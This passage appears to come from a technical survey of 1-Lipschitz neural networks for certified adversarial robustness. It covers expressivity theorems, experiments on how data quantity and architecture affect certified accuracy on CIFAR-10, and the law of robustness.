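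One residual layer can therefore do exactly what MaxMin does.

The first theorem lets the width and depth grow and doesn't limit the norm of the first matrix, but it requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce in training. A second theorem adds linear maps with limited norms between the residual layers. The hidden width can then stay fixed while the depth grows, and simple limits on each layer guarantee that the network is 1-Lipschitz.

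None of these theorems establishes how large the network must be or whether training will find the right weights. On MNIST, Kuang and colleagues found that training losses differed several-fold between architectures with the same limit on the constant, though test accuracy hardly changed. The limit is useful when the data are noisy. In experiments in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (Tanielian and Biau, 2020), unconstrained ReLU networks overfitted noisy data and reached a constant of about 2.7, while GroupSort networks did better.

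### Too little data or the wrong architecture

If 1-Lipschitz networks can express good classifiers, their low certified accuracy on new images needs another explanation. Prach and Lampert argue that the main cause is a shortage of data.

They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on parts of the CIFAR-10 training set, making more passes through the smaller sets so that every run used the same computation. Each doubling of the data raised certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 by about five percentage points. More computation on the same data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. With long training, a convolutional network and a fully connected one did about equally well, although convolution greatly helps ordinary classifiers.

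After 3,000 passes without data augmentation, a fully connected network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training set even at radius 1. Two images of different classes can both have a certified radius of 1 only if they are at least 2 apart, so nearly all the training images must be well separated from those of other classes in the Euclidean norm. Certified accuracy on the test set was much lower at every radius. Prach and Lampert also built a single architecture that reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy, depending on the loss. No loss let it both generalise well and be certifiably robust on the training data.

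A theorem in the same paper explains how this can happen. Let the first d − 1 coordinates of each input be random signs, let the label be an arbitrary function φ of those signs, and let the last coordinate be δ times the label, for a tiny δ. The sign of the last coordinate predicts the label with 100% accuracy, but a classifier needs a slope of 1/δ in that coordinate to produce scores of ±1, and an attacker can erase it. A robust classifier has to learn φ. Two different sign patterns are at least 2 apart, so a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can fit φ perfectly, but knowing φ at one pattern doesn't help predict it at another. For 50,000 examples the theorem uses 23 dimensions, which gives about 4.2 million patterns. The training data covers at most 1.2% of them, so any learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

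As in this example, much of the information that ordinary networks rely on in CIFAR-10 is too faint for a network with a small Lipschitz constant to use. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data varies along them. Without the first 512 components, only about 2% of the variance is left, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy. The first 16 components contain 72% of the variance, and a network that used only those reached about 43%. When they kept the first 16 components and those after the first 512, ordinary test accuracy was 86% and robust accuracy was 35%.

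The evidence that data matters is strong, but architecture also matters. Among networks trained only on the 50,000 real images, certified accuracy at this radius ranges from 64.0% to 73.2% in the CIFAR-10 table of the section on training. That difference is about as large as the gain from nearly two doublings of the data, though part of it comes from network size and the choice of loss. At five points per doubling, raising the certified accuracy of Prach and Lampert's network from 61.7% to 93.2%, its ordinary accuracy, would take more than six doublings, or about four million images. The true number is probably higher, because on MNIST the curve flattened as accuracy approached 100%.

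More data may also require larger networks. Prach and Lampert expect the capacity of current models to become a limit once datasets are a few orders of magnitude larger. The law of robustness supports this for noisy labels, since doubling n without adding parameters raises √(nd/p) by a factor of √2.
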